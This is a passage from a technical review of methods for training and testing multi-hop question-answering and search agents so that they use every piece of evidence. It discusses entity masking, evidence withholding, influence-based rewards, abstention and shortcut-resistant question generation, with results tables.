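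Unlike BAR-RAG, this method withholds the answer, but the agent can respond by searching again. The method may also create its own shortcuts, because the model that writes the documents receives the full question and its gold answer. If an agent asked only who designed the Tolvane Lighthouse, a "useful" document could mention that Merrick came from Eskerby, giving the agent the final answer after one search.

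Sun, Qiao and colleagues compared training under rising noise to training with a constant 50% chance of noisy documents. Scores are exact match averaged over seven benchmarks, and the last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Rising noise | Constant noise | Average noise under the rising schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.5 | 32.6 | About 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.1 | 34.8 | About 35% |

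They conclude that an easy-to-hard order works better. But for these smaller models the noise rose only from 0 to 25%, or from 25% to 50%, so the agents with rising noise also had fewer noisy documents overall. The result could just as well mean that easier evidence is better. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the total noise the same and change only its order. Llama also scored slightly lower with the rising schedule on two of the four multi-hop benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

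Other work gives little support for the idea that harder evidence is simply better. *RAG-RL* (2025) reports no conclusive support in reinforcement learning for the usual assumptions about easy-to-hard training. Its reader model, also called RAG-RL, learned more from a mixture of easy and hard contexts than from hard ones alone. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) notes that a lower success rate does not necessarily give a model more to learn from.

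### Harder distractors with a reward for the steps

Hard evidence may help more when the reward also depends on how the model reaches its answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, trained models on a dataset that includes irrelevant and misleading text. They rewarded one version only for correct answers, and another also for identifying the helpful information in its reasoning. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results when the test included misleading text written for each question. The overall score covers 11 datasets, including some on mathematics and the use of software tools.

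| Training | Overall score | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 29.0 | 17.5 |
| Reward for answers | 31.5 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| Reward for answers and helpful information | 33.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

The additional reward improved the overall score but had mixed effects on the two multi-hop datasets. Both versions trained on the same noisy material, so the comparison shows the effect of the reward, not of harder evidence.

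Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, made a similar comparison with distractors taken from real searches. They generated 2,815 eight-hop questions and recorded a search agent's attempts to answer them. The hardest distractors were documents that the agent had opened but not cited, since these had seemed worth reading. Easier distractors were documents that had appeared in its search results but that it never opened. The model then had to answer from a context of up to 128,000 tokens that contained the supporting passages and these distractors.

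They also rewarded correct answers more if the response named the intermediate people, places and things on the intended route. The formula is the same as in *Chaining the Evidence*, with named entities in place of supported statements. A wrong answer gets no reward, so a model can't earn one just by listing names. A reward for answers alone would miss errors like one Lin and colleagues describe, where a model correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" even though it had identified the wrong song at an earlier hop, "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance".

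The table shows average scores on five long-context benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Hard distractors, reward for answers | Hard distractors, reward for answers and entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

Training on hard distractors barely helped the two smaller models when the reward depended only on the answer. Adding the entity reward raised Qwen3-4B's score by 5.3 points, but raised the other two models' scores by only about 1 point each.

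Both versions were trained with the same distractors, so this comparison also shows only the effect of the reward. It does not show that the model skips fewer steps, since a response can name an entity without using it to reach the next one. The benchmarks also test many long-context skills, including finding a particular reply in a long conversation, so a higher average may partly reflect the model getting better at locating information.

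## What do methods that hide or remove the evidence achieve?

Some methods remove the names in the text, withhold part of the evidence during training, or block an agent's access to its search results while a program computes its reward. These methods can reduce guessing and recall from memory, but there is less evidence that they make a model complete every step.

### Hiding the names

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) wanted to test reading without the help of general knowledge. They made about a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by replacing one name in a summary bullet point with a blank. Many of these questions can be answered without the article. For example, a language model trained on the Daily Mail would easily complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer".

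They therefore hid the names in three steps:

1. A program finds all the expressions in an article that refer to the same person or thing.
2. It replaces them with a marker. In one article, Jeremy Clarkson becomes "ent212" and the producer Oisin Tymon becomes "ent193".
3. It shuffles the markers each time the model receives the article, so the model cannot learn facts about "ent212".

Hermann and colleagues concluded that scores on these questions measure reading comprehension. But the markers still show how often an article mentions each name, and the most frequent marker was the answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a simple classifier from such clues, including whether the words around the blank match those around a marker. It scored 67.9% on CNN, compared with 63.8% for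 the best model in the original paper. They also checked 100 of the questions by hand.

| What the question requires | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Matching nearly identical words | 13% |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41% |
| Using a partial clue | 19% |
| Combining several sentences | 2% |
| Unanswerable because the program confused names | 8% |
| Ambiguous or very hard for people | 17% |

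Replacing the names with markers made recall less useful, but few of the questions needed more than one sentence of the article. The replacement also damaged some questions. In one case, the program gave the same organisation two different markers, so the question no longer matched the article.

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, used the same idea for questions that should require several documents. One question in their WikiHop dataset is which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in, with a list of options. One document places the gardens in Mumbai, and another places Mumbai in India.

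The first version of the dataset had a strong statistical shortcut. If the documents included the article about London, for instance, the answer was probably the United Kingdom. A program that used only such correlations scored 74.6%. Filtering the dataset lowered the score to 36.7% but also removed more than 90% of the training questions.

Masking keeps all the questions. Welbl and colleagues replaced every option in the documents with one of 100 placeholders, such as "MASK7", and reassigned the placeholders for each question. They did the same for MedHop, a smaller dataset about drug interactions. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after masking. FastQA, like BiDAF, is a neural reader.

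| Method | WikiHop | MedHop |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.5 → 12.2 | 13.9 → 14.1 |
| Most common answer to this type of question | 38.8 → 12.0 | 58.4 → 10.4 |
| Coincidences between documents and answers | 36.7 → 7.4 | 44.9 → 15.2 |
| FastQA | 25.7 → 35.8 | 23.1 → 31.3 |
| BiDAF | 42.9 → 54.5 | 47.8 → 33.7 |

Masking brought the two statistical methods down to about chance or below. Chen and Durrett later showed that, with the names visible, their model could choose the right WikiHop option for 59.7% of questions without receiving any documents. In one example, the names revealed the answer because only one option was an organisation that could have employed the person in the question.

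BiDAF may have scored higher on masked WikiHop because the answers were easier to pick out, not because it reasoned better. A placeholder is a single word from a short list, while a name can be several words long. In MedHop, where the drug names were already single-word codes, BiDAF's score fell by 14 points after masking.

Li and colleagues found sensitivity to the wording of placeholders, but the placeholders can also become a clue to the answer. BiDAF scored 99.3% on masked MedHop when Welbl and colleagues supplied only the documents on the route to the answer. They attribute the score to the model learning what a placeholder looks like.

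Masking the names did not make the first hop necessary either. In the lighthouse example, the phrase "the architect of the Tolvane Lighthouse, a native of MASK7" would still answer the whole question. When Welbl and colleagues removed every document that mentioned none of the options, including the first documents on the route to the answer, BiDAF's accuracy on masked WikiHop fell only from 54.5% to 44.6%. On questions that people had confirmed to need several documents, it fell from 59.8% to 57.7%. Removing documents also left less text to search, which may have offset some of the loss.

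### Teaching a reader to doubt incomplete evidence

In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) removed evidence instead of names. They trained a reader model on four kinds of context from HotpotQA so that it would assign high confidence to an answer only when the text supports it.

| Context | What the reader should learn |
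|---|---|
| Both supporting paragraphs | Give the answer |
| Two distractors | Report that there is no answer |
| The answer without all the evidence for it | Avoid being confident |
| Only the sentences that the answer seems to depend on | Give the answer |

To build the last kind without human labels for sentences, they start with the sentence that contains the answer and add others one at a time, up to a limit of five rounds. Each time, they choose the sentence s with the highest value of

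[P(E + s) − P(E)] + [P(D) − P(D without E and s)]

P is the probability that the reader gives the correct answer, E is the set of sentences chosen so far, and D is the full text. The first difference is the benefit of adding the sentence, and the second is the harm of removing it along with those already chosen. On the training data, this procedure found 87% of the sentences that human annotators had marked, but the annotators had not marked 39% of the sentences it chose.

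A simple way to make the reader less confident about incomplete evidence is to push it towards giving every possible answer the same probability. But this can also make it less confident when the evidence is complete. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second output layer and train it to answer from incomplete evidence, so that it learns the shortcut. They then train the main output to differ from it:

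loss = −log P_shortcut(answer) − λ × KL(P_shortcut ‖ P_main)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ, set to 0.01, controls the strength of this pressure.

They tested the reader on all 7,405 HotpotQA validation questions and on a challenge set of 1,653 questions that a single-paragraph reader had got completely wrong. The table gives F1 scores.

| Reader | All questions | Challenge set |
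|---|---|---|
| Trained on single paragraphs, tested on pairs | 62.0 | 30.1 |
| New method without the last two kinds of context | 66.4 | 40.8 |
| With incomplete evidence added | 68.5 | 40.8 |
| With both kinds added | 70.2 | 44.6 |

The full method did not reduce ordinary accuracy, since the older reader scored only 68.7 even when tested on single paragraphs, as in its training. The contexts with incomplete evidence were supposed to discourage shortcuts, but they did not improve the challenge score by themselves. The extra 3.8 points came only after Lee and colleagues added the contexts with selected evidence.

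Tests with only single paragraphs give better evidence that the new reader's behavior changed. Its score fell to 32.6 in these tests, less than half that of the reader trained on single paragraphs. Part of this gap may come from the new reader having had less exposure to such short contexts.

### Subtracting the effect of single facts

In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of combining facts from the effect of each fact alone. Their method starts with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. Q is the question, S is one paragraph, C is all the other paragraphs, and Y is the output. The graph has three routes to the output:

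- **Q and S → K₁ → Y:** the reader uses only the one paragraph.
- **Q and C → K₂ → Y:** the reader uses only the other paragraphs.
- **K₁ and K₂ → K → Y:** the reader combines what it found in both.

The first two routes are shortcuts. To isolate the third, Guo and colleagues define its effect as

Y(K₁, K₂, K) − Y(K₁, K₂, K*)

where K* means that the reader has both pieces of information but has not combined them. No input text can create this condition, because a reader that receives both pieces can always combine them. They therefore replace the second term with a learned value, B. The procedure has five steps:

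1. Run the reader with S, but replace C with paragraphs from other questions. Call the output Y₁.
2. Run it with C and a damaged copy of S, in which a program has selected 15% of the tokens and replaced most of them. Call the output Y₂.
3. Run it with S and C intact. Call the output Y₃.
4. During training, compare Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ − B with the correct answer and adjust the reader.
5. When the reader is in use, calculate only Y₃ − B.

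Suppose the reader's scores for "Eskerby" are 2, 0.5 and 3 in the three runs, and B is 1. The total is 4.5 in training, but the score is 2 in use. The first two runs are meant to absorb the shortcuts during training so that the third can specialise in combining facts. However, the same network produces all three outputs, so nothing guarantees that Y₃ is free of shortcuts. The damaged paragraph also keeps at least 85% of its tokens and may still contain much of the evidence.

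Guo and colleagues tested the method on four readers with the DiRe probe. A lower score on this probe means that a reader does worse without connected facts. The table gives answer F1 scores before and after applying the method.

| Reader | Ordinary score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 |

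The method had little effect on BERT's and XLNet's answers, and DFGN got better at answering without connecting the facts. HGN improved most on the probe but lost 2.4 points of ordinary accuracy. The method worked better for identifying supporting sentences, where BERT's probe score fell from 64.1 to 54.6 while its ordinary score fell by only one point.

When Guo and colleagues blocked just one shortcut, BERT's probe score for answers rose from 47.5 to 48.8 or 50.2, depending on which shortcut they blocked. They suggest that the model can then use the other one instead.

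### Leaving the key document out

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) adapted a language model to a particular collection of documents by removing the key documents from some of its training examples. Every example has a question and several distractors, but only a share P of the examples also include the document or documents that contain the answer. In both cases, the target is a written explanation with quotations, followed by the correct answer.

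Performance on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA was best when 40%, 60% or 100% of training examples kept their key documents, depending on the dataset. Leaving out key documents therefore helped in some cases, but where 100% was best, any removal reduced performance.

The benefit probably comes from memory, since Zhang and colleagues write that removing the document compels the model to memorise answers. This can be useful when people will later ask about the same collection, which is the case the method is designed for. But it is nearly the opposite of teaching a model to reason from the passages it receives. The target also contains quotations from the key document, so a model trained without that document may learn to quote text it does not have.

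A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full RAFT method scored 35.3 on HotpotQA, while a version trained only on questions and answers and then given documents scored 4.4. Little of this gain comes from removing the key document from some training examples, because the comparison model had not learned to use documents, and training without the written explanations lowered RAFT's score to 25.6. In the test that varied the share of training examples containing the key document, the model always received that document among its five at test time, so the results don't show what it does when retrieval fails.

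### Hiding search results to compute a reward

In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to stop agents from searching only to confirm what they remember. Their training method, CIPO, rewards an agent when its search results influence its next step.

After a search, the agent writes some reasoning and usually another query. A frozen copy of the agent then computes how probable this text was, first with access to the latest results and then without it. The reward for a next step of m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, is

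reward = (1/m) × [Σ log π(yⱼ | h, E, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − Σ log π(yⱼ | h, hidden E, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)]

where π is the frozen copy, h is everything before the results, and E is the results. To hide E, the program prevents the tokens of the next step from attending to it. The results stay in the text, so this method needs no placeholder.

Suppose the agent searches for the designer of the Tolvane Lighthouse, finds Merrick's name, and writes a three-token query about her. With the results, the tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. Without them, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.4 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.0036. The reward is

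log(0.36 / 0.0036) / 3 = log(100) / 3 ≈ 1.54

If the agent already remembered Merrick, the product without the results might be 0.288, and the reward would be only about 0.07.

CIPO compares these rewards across 16 attempts at the same question and does the same for the final-answer reward. Each step also receives credit for later steps, so a useful early search receives more credit when the final answer is correct.

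On seven question-answering benchmarks, CIPO reached an average F1 of 50.4 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.7 for the next-best method. It scored slightly below the best competing method on PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The extra calculation slowed each training step by 4.6% but is not needed when the agent is in use.

Guo and colleagues also tested the two rewards separately. The middle columns show the share of attempts that depended on each kind of evidence, according to their evaluation, which used language models.

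| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter model | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Influence of search results only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

Rewarding influence alone also made the agent respond more to irrelevant text, but the reward for correct answers seems to have corrected this. The table probably overstates the gain from CIPO. The table's first row has the same scores as the Search-R1 baseline on all seven benchmarks, while the paper's own GRPO comparison averages 42.9. Measured against GRPO, the gain is 7.5 points instead of 13.2.

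Another test with a 3-billion-parameter model suggests that performance depends on which text the program hides. Average F1 was 45.6 when it hid all the latest results, 38.2 when it hid a random stretch of the context, and 34.5 when it hid only unhelpful evidence.

CIPO reduces reliance on memory more directly than it reduces copying. If a search returned the sentence about the native of Eskerby, the agent could write "the architect came from Eskerby" as its next reasoning step and earn a high reward, because that step would be very unlikely without the search result. The method therefore rewards the agent for using the evidence, whether or not it works through both hops.

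*Search-G1* (2026) describes a related method that also estimates whether an agent could have answered without searching. The paper reports that its agent depends more on evidence and searches less than other search agents, with competitive accuracy.

### When the right response is to abstain

Removing evidence can make a question unanswerable. If the lighthouse question comes with only the passage about Merrick's birthplace, the correct response is that the evidence is insufficient, and training the model to answer "Eskerby" would reward a guess. If that passage is missing too, the same training can reward only recall or a lucky guess.

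RAFT has this problem because it keeps the correct answer as the target. Lee and colleagues' method avoids it by discouraging confidence, and the DiRe transformation avoids it by requiring the label "insufficient". CIPO avoids it because the agent has the evidence when it writes each step and loses access only when the program computes the reward.

Models do not reliably abstain by themselves when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that they often gave wrong answers in such cases, and that they abstained less with retrieval than without it. Partial evidence can make this worse. In *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B abstained in 83.8% of cases when the page lacked a fact, but in only 55.3% when the page gave just a broader category, such as the family of a disease instead of the exact disease. A method that removes an answer but leaves a strong hint may therefore encourage guessing.

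*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that were told to abstain, both when evidence was missing and when a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one in the passages. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the instruction worked well for missing evidence but not for misleading evidence.

When researchers remove evidence, they also need to separate refusals from answers given from memory. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this for 400 questions from each of three datasets after removing the supporting passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its standard search system refused to answer 91.3% of the questions, answered 5.0% wrongly and still answered 3.8% correctly. Counting only correct answers would have grouped the refusals with the wrong answers.

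Training can make models abstain more, but often with serious drawbacks. *GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and warns that rewarding only the final outcome can distort how a model judges whether its evidence is sufficient. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured the trade-off for two models trained to abstain with another method, Trust-Align.

| Model | Correct abstentions, before and after | Answer accuracy, before and after | Answerable questions attempted after training |
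|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% | 42.7% |

Part of this loss arises because Trust-Align teaches models to abstain whenever the documents do not state the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts correct answers from memory. Trust-Align's rule could also make a model wrongly abstain on multi-hop questions if the model applied it to each document separately, because the answer may follow only from several documents together.

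## How can questions be built so that no single passage gives the answer away?

A designer can try to write questions that need several passages from the start, rather than hide or remove evidence for existing questions. HotpotQA's crowd workers always saw two paragraphs but still wrote many questions that need only one, so the designer also has to test for shortcuts in the parts of a question, the finished question, or an agent's search for the answer.

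### Testing the parts of a question

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, each with an answer and a supporting paragraph. Two of these can form a two-hop question if the first answer is a named entity that the second question mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. A pair like this goes through six steps:

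1. **Match the entity.** Three automatic checks have to agree that both questions mean the same Sam Nujoma.
2. **Test the first question without its paragraph.** Two trained models try to name the first president from memory. If their answers have an average F1 of 0.5 or more, the program drops the pair.
3. **Test the second question without the link.** The program masks Nujoma's name, which leaves "Who succeeded ___?", and gives the models the supporting paragraph with nine distractors. If they still find Pohamba, the first hop is unnecessary and the program drops the pair.
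4. **Separate training from testing.** No single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the validation or test set.
5. **Add distractors.** The program searches with both questions, minus Nujoma's name, and fills the context up to 20 paragraphs. It searches only paragraphs that support other single-hop questions.
6. **Write the final question.** A crowd worker turns the pair into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

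Longer questions link several pairs that have passed. If M is the trained model, C is the context, and part qᵢ of a question builds on the earlier answer aⱼ, the two requirements are

M(qᵢ without aⱼ, C) ≠ aᵢ for every such link

M(qᵢ, no context) ≠ aᵢ for every part

In practice, Trivedi and colleagues applied the second requirement only to the first question of each pair. Only 26.5% of second questions passed the filter for the first requirement.

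To measure the effect, they trained readers on 20,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives answer F1 scores. The first row comes from the DiRe probe, which measures how well a reader can do without connecting the facts.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
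| Question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Disconnected reasoning is much less successful on MuSiQue, partly because the questions are harder for models in general. Given all the evidence, the type of reader used for the probe scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. On both datasets, its score for disconnected reasoning is about 80% of its ordinary score.

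Comparing filtered questions with unfiltered ones gives better evidence that the filter works. On unfiltered questions, a reader with one paragraph scored 59.2 and a reader with all of them scored 60.6, so the other paragraphs added only 1.4 points. On filtered questions, the scores were 32.0 and 42.3, a difference of 10.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because a language model wrote the unfiltered questions and people wrote the filtered ones.

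The other steps matter too. When Trivedi and colleagues split the questions at random instead of separating their parts, a reader that never received the question scored 69.5, probably by recognising answers and paragraphs from training. A reader without the question could also pick out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from the whole of Wikipedia, but its score fell to zero when the distractors were paragraphs that support other questions.

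Some shortcuts seem to remain. A reader that splits each question into parts and answers them in turn scored 57.9 on two-hop, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions, a decline we would expect if every hop adds a chance of error. An ordinary reader scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, which suggests that it was not completing them all. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the validation questions, using models trained on the final dataset, 21% of the second questions failed it.

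The filter also tests only the component questions, and never tests the finished question with a single paragraph. Suppose the paragraph about Pohamba describes him as the successor to "Sam Nujoma, the first president of Namibia". That paragraph would answer the whole question by itself, but masking Nujoma's name in the second question would not expose the problem. The filter also depends on models from 2021. A current language model may be able to name Namibia's first president without a passage, so designers would have to repeat the test with newer models.

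A stricter version of the dataset, MuSiQue-Full, adds a sufficiency test like the one used with the DiRe probe, with a second context that lacks the answer to one part of the question. On the test set, this lowered the one-paragraph reader's score from 35.7 to 2.3 and the best ordinary reader's score from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Questions with hops in name only

Crowd workers are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models write the questions. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the proposer, receives a Wikipedia passage and writes a question with a requested number of hops. The other, the solver, learns to answer the proposer's questions by searching.

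The proposer's reward depends on how hard its question is for the solver. If the solver succeeds in k of n attempts, the reward is

(n − k) / (n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

With five solver attempts per question, the proposer's reward is 1 if one attempt succeeds, 0.25 if four succeed, and 0 if all or none do. Correct formatting adds up to 0.5. The proposer's instructions require exactly one search for each hop after the first and forbid hops that a solver could skip, but neither part of the reward depends on how many searches the proposer makes.

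*Dr. Free* reports what happened when its creators ran this method with two different models and examined the questions labelled as multi-hop.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions labelled as two to four hops | 20,201 | 20,321 |
| Written without any search | 99.995% | 84.73% |
| Answer already in the starting passage | 96.4% | 83.9% |

With the smaller model, the proposer used search when writing only one of the 20,201 questions. One question labeled as four-hop asks on which beach an Australian battalion landed during the invasion of Lae, and the starting passage gives the answer, Red Beach. Such a question can still be hard for the solver, which has to find the passage itself. The difficulty reward is therefore much the same for a question about an obscure fact as for one that connects several facts.

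Yue and colleagues did not test their own questions for this problem. They used a language model to classify 500 questions from two earlier generators and found that more than 93% from each were single-hop. For their own system, Dr. Zero, they reported instead that 60% of the prompts were for questions with two to four hops.

The audit comes from the creators of a competing method, and a passage can contain the answer string without answering the question. But a second test supports the finding. GPT-4o correctly answered 81 of 100 Dr. Zero questions when given only the starting passage.

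### Rewarding the need for every passage

Dr. Free changes how the proposer gets its evidence and how it is rewarded. A program first picks a chain of facts from Wikidata, such as from a lighthouse to its architect and then to a town. It keeps only chains in which each fact leads to one clear next step and a search can find every passage. The proposer receives the whole chain with its passages and writes a question without searching.

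The reward depends on how probable the correct answer is with different evidence. As in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, a frozen model computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Call this ℓ(c) when the model receives the question and a context c. The gain compares the full set of passages with the most helpful shortcut context in a set B:

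gain = ℓ(all passages) − max ℓ(b), over all b in B

reward = 3 × tanh( max(0, gain) / 3 )

The second formula turns negative gains into zero and keeps the reward below 3. A smaller reward, up to 0.2, depends on the format. For the lighthouse question, the shortcut contexts would be:

| Shortcut context | Text for the lighthouse question | What a high probability would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | None | The model can recall or guess the answer |
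| Starting passage | "Ada Merrick designed the Tolvane Lighthouse." | No search is needed |
| One search | The top results for the whole question | One query is enough |
| Each later passage alone | "Ada Merrick was born in Eskerby." | The model can skip the earlier hop |

This comparison covers the case that MuSiQue's filter misses, because it tests the finished question with each passage separately. (The pipeline behind CRUMQs addressed the same problem less directly, by having a language model rate whether the context was necessary.)

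One generated question started from Lake Ontario and had the answer Saint Lawrence. Without the starting passage among the shortcut contexts, its gain was +1.422. The answer's average token probability was thus about e^1.422, or 4.1, times as high with all the passages as with the best remaining shortcut. The question would have earned a reward of

3 × tanh(1.422 / 3) ≈ 1.32

Including the starting passage by itself in the comparison changed the gain to −0.953, and the reward fell to zero. The answer was about 2.6 times as probable per token with that passage alone as with all the passages, perhaps because the extra text made the answer harder to pick out. In another case, including each passage by itself changed the gain from +9.754 to −0.117.

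The list of contexts includes no pairs of passages, so a three-hop question that needs only two of its three passages could still earn a reward.

As a check on the results, GPT-4o tried to answer 100 questions from each method with the same kinds of partial evidence. The table shows how many it answered correctly. "Chains with difficulty reward" uses the Wikidata chains but keeps a reward like Dr. Zero's.

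| Method | No passage | Starting passage | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17 | 81 | 65 | 88 |
| Chains with difficulty reward | 48 | 20 | 45 | 51 |
| Dr. Free | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Dr. Free's questions are harder to answer from partial evidence. However, the audit had no condition with all the passages, so some of the low numbers may come from unclear questions. For example, one published question is "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?", with the answer "Walker family".

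### What the new reward adds to training

Solvers trained on Dr. Free's questions scored higher than those trained with Dr. Zero. Across five models, the gain in average exact match on four multi-hop benchmarks ranged from 1.7 points with Qwen3-4B to 9.5 points with Qwen2.5-3B. This fits the audit, in which the proposer based on Qwen2.5-3B almost never searched, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

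Some of the gains depend heavily on the small Bamboogle benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 6.0 points, but by only 1.9 without Bamboogle.

The creators also changed the chains and the reward separately, using Qwen2.5-3B. The averages below are for the same four benchmarks.

| How the proposer gets evidence | Proposer's reward | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Its own searches (Dr. Zero) | Difficulty | 22.0 |
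| Its own searches | Gain over shortcuts | 26.9 |
| Wikidata chains | No training | 20.0 |
| Wikidata chains | Difficulty | 26.7 |
| Wikidata chains | Both rewards | 26.7 |
| Wikidata chains | Gain over shortcuts | 31.5 |

Replacing the difficulty reward with the new one, while keeping the chains the same, adds 4.8 points, which is the best estimate of the new reward's contribution. The full 9.5-point gain over Dr. Zero also reflects a different mix of questions. Dr. Zero uses more one-hop questions than questions of any other length, while Dr. Free uses equal numbers of one-, two- and three-hop questions. With a mix closer to Dr. Zero's, Dr. Free's average fell from 31.5 to 27.6.

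An incomplete list of shortcuts can work less well than no list. Across all seven benchmarks, including the single-hop ones, the full method averaged 37.5, and the difficulty reward, which uses no such list, averaged 34.3. Leaving only the starting passage off the list lowered the full method's average to 31.6, and leaving off only the single later passages lowered it to 32.1. The proposer may have learned to write questions with whichever shortcut the reward no longer covered.

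The new questions may be clearer or cover more varied subjects, so higher scores do not show that the solver completes more of the hops.

### The cheapest route to an answer

Dr. Free tests fixed contexts, but an agent on the open web can find pages that the question's designer never considered. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng and colleagues therefore consider every route to the answer. Their questions, like those in BrowseComp, combine many clues, but an agent may need only a few of these clues to find the answer.

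Call a set of clues P identifying if only one answer fits all of them. Deng and colleagues prove that

number of searches ≥ min over identifying sets P of max{ E(P), D(P) }

For a set of clues P, E(P) is the smallest number of searches that could return evidence for every clue, if the agent knew from the start what to search for. D(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each one needs a name or fact from the one before, on the route that keeps this chain shortest. The search effort a question requires depends on the easiest set of clues that identifies the answer, so adding clues or hops does not make the question harder if an easy set remains.

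For the lighthouse question, suppose each supporting sentence is on a separate page and each search finds one page. The agent needs two pages, and it needs Merrick's name before it can search for her birthplace, so E and D are both 2. If another page contains the sentence about the native of Eskerby, E and D both fall to 1.

The bound applies to an ideal agent that never guesses or uses its memory. Deng and colleagues list three kinds of shortcut that come from the question and a fourth that comes from the agent's own knowledge. The table gives one of their examples of each and how FORT, their method for generating questions, addresses it.

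| Shortcut risk | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| One page confirms several clues | A single search result names the Samoan company Grey Investment Group and describes its hospitality business | Take facts from different kinds of sources, and derive facts that no page is likely to state |
| One clue is almost enough | A question has four clues about a year, but the date of a colour television broadcast already points to 1951 | Choose clues that fit many answers separately but only one together |
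| The question contains a searchable name, number or phrase | A search for the quotation "want to work, not protest" leads to the union leader Jack Munro | Leave out names, and replace exact values with ranges or descriptions |
| The agent already knows the answer | A model proposes Cleopatra before its first search | Start from obscure subjects, and revise questions after a test search |

A derived fact might be that two artists performed at the same venue, which an agent can establish only by finding a record for each artist. FORT might hide a searchable value by replacing "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century". Hiding such values also addresses a habit that agents learned in *PhantomEnvironments*, where they could use details such as a date of birth to search for the whole question at once.

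After drafting a question, the system has a strong search agent try to answer it. If the agent succeeds with fewer than 30 retrieval calls, the system revises the question once to remove shortcuts. If the agent fails, the system makes the vaguest clues more specific. Revision fixed 70% of the drafts with suspected shortcuts, and the average number of calls for these drafts rose from 28.7 to 55.6.

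### Long searches with early answers

Nobody can compute the minimum effort needed to answer a question on the open web, so Deng and colleagues measure what an agent does when it succeeds. They record how many retrieval calls the agent makes, the round in which the answer first appears in its results or its own text, and whether the agent names the answer before any result contains it. Human annotators checked the last measure and found this behaviour in 89 of 100 runs it had flagged and 3 of 100 it had not.

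In *OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) generate questions from groups of linked web pages and replace names with vague descriptions so that agents cannot search for them directly. They keep a question if a strong model fails to answer it from memory but succeeds with all the extracted evidence. Neither test shows whether a single page would be enough. As evidence of difficulty, they report that a model made an average of 46 tool calls on their Chinese questions, compared with 27 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, but the number of calls alone can be misleading.

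Deng and colleagues ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 OpenSeeker questions. Its successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, yet the answer first appeared in round 2.5 on average. In 20% of these runs, the agent named the answer before finding any evidence for it.

An agent can make several calls in one round, so these figures do not mean that the answer appeared after 5% of the search. The answer can also appear among many other names before the agent has a reason to choose it, and the later searches may be useful for checking. Still, the result shows that a search can continue long after the answer first appears.

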